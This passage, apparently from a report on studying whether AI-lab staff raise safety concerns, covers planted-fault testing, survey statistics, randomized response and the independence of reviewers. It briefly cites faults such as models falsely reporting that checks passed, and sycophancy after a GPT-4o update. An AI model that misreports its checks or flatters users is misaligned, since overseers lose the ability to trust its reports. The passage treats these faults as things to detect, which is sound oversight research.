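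Planted test cases can help to separate the two main explanations. The researchers put faults that they already know about, such as false reports of completed checks, into the logs that staff normally read. Software engineers have long used a similar method, called error seeding, to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. If staff report 40% of the planted faults, they probably report about 40% of similar real ones, so 20 real reports suggest about 50 real faults. In this invented example, the researchers plant 40 faults each quarter:

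| | Planted faults reported | Real faults reported | Estimated real faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 16 of 40 (40%) | 20 | 50 |
| Second quarter, if staff report more | 32 of 40 (80%) | 40 | 50 |
| Second quarter, if the models are worse | 16 of 40 (40%) | 40 | 100 |

These estimates are rough. With 16 of 40 planted faults reported, the true reporting rate could easily be from 26% to 55%, so the 20 real reports could reflect between about 36 and 76 faults. The method also assumes that planted faults are as easy to notice as real ones. Researchers can only plant the kinds of fault they have thought of, and they would probably not have thought to plant sycophancy before the GPT-4o update.

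Engineers might report more faults because they notice more of them, rather than because they have greater trust. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could plant some obvious faults, such as a log with "CHECKS NOT RUN" above a report that the checks had passed. If engineers open that log and don't report the fault, the reason isn't that they failed to notice it.

Planting faults has its own risks. Someone on the safety team has to know which cases are false, so that nobody delays a real release over one. Staff who discover that the lab has been secretly testing them may trust it less, and trust is part of what the study is meant to measure. The lab could announce beforehand that planted cases will appear during the year and promise never to use them in performance reviews. But then an engineer who finds a real fault might dismiss it as another test. Revealing each planted case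 within a day of the report would limit this problem, as long as staff must report every fault they find, even if they suspect it is a test.

### What 400 respondents can show

People on the same team share a manager, a launch date and the same gossip, so their answers tend to be similar. The tenth reply from a team therefore adds less information than the first. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, which depends on the number of people per team (m) and the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation associated with team membership:

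Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

With teams of ten and an ICC of 0.15, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.15 = 2.35. Dividing 400 by 2.35 gives about 170, so the 400 respondents give only as much information about an average as 170 independent people would. If half of them said they had raised their last concern, the margin of error would be about 7.5 percentage points instead of 5. Smaller teams would reduce this loss, since 400 people in 80 teams of five would give as much information as 250 independent respondents.

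This loss of precision matters most when comparing labs. If the 40 teams come equally from four labs, each lab's 100 respondents provide about as much information as 43 independent respondents. Suppose 50% of staff at one lab and 65% at another say they raised their last concern. The 95% interval for that 15-point difference runs from −6 to 36 points, so the second lab's true rate could be much higher than the first's or slightly lower.

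Surveying every employee would shrink the interval, but there would still be only four labs. Even a perfect match, in which a better climate always went with a higher reporting rate, would occur by chance one time in 24. The labs also differ in size, age, products and the people they hire, and any of these could explain the pattern. A ranking of the labs would probably get far more attention than it deserves.

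Comparing teams within labs is more promising, although 40 teams may be too few. With 40 teams, a correlation between climate and reporting would have to be at least 0.31 to be statistically significant, and the correlations between climate and dysfunctional behavior in Parboteeah and colleagues' meta-analysis were all smaller. About 100 teams would be enough to reliably detect a correlation of 0.28. Counts of concerns are also very noisy in small teams. If every team raised an average of one concern per quarter, 37% of teams would raise none in a given quarter by chance. Researchers would need at least a year of data before they could conclude that a team doesn't raise concerns.

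### Confidentiality and who could run the study

Researchers need to know which team each person belongs to, but worried staff will not want to disclose this. In a team of ten, knowing that a respondent is a woman who joined in March may be enough to identify her. The researchers should therefore ask for very little personal information, use codes for teams, and keep the list that links codes to teams outside the lab. Managers should never see the results for their own team.

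AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete its survey, to spot fake respondents. Both aims are sensible, but an engineer nervous enough to take the survey on a private phone may well notice the contradiction and be alarmed.

For the most sensitive questions, researchers could use a version of randomized response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. Each person privately tosses a coin before answering "Have you withheld a safety concern this year?" Those who get heads say yes, and the rest answer truthfully. A yes therefore doesn't show whether that person has withheld a concern. If 60% of people say yes, about 50 percentage points come from the coin and the other 10 from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% have withheld a concern. This method is less precise than asking directly. With 400 people, the margin of error would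 be about 10 percentage points, compared with 4 for a direct question, ignoring any similarity in answers within teams.

Staff may withhold information from reviewers for reasons other than fear of managers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that staff who have signed confidentiality agreements may worry about breaching them, and that groups may be more dishonest when their members share a reward, such as a rise in the company's value. It recommends that management explain exactly what employees may tell reviewers. A review could also help to prove negligence if it showed that the company knew about a danger and did nothing, so a lab's lawyers might prefer to avoid one.

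A lab could run the study most easily, since it has the logs, team lists and staff email addresses, but frightened staff would have little reason to trust it. AIWI is independent and says it will not rank companies, which removes one motive for staff to flatter their employer. AIWI gives up little by promising this, since a ranking would mean so little statistically. But it cannot plant faults or count internal reports, and companies may resist it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels.

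Outside evaluators have better access. The assessors working inside OpenAI can already talk to employees, and METR has a similar agreement with Anthropic. These evaluators are mainly experts in testing models, so they would need help from university researchers who know how to survey people and who answer to an ethics board.

The terms of access would matter as much as the researchers' skill. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review for METR. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. A veto would damage a climate study more, because if labs blocked unflattering results, the public would see results only from teams that speak up. A lab could keep the right to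 remove trade secrets and security details but give up the right to stop publication.

Staff shouldn't have to take a promise of confidentiality on faith. The researchers could publish their contract with the lab before the survey opens, so that engineers can check who will see their answers before giving any.
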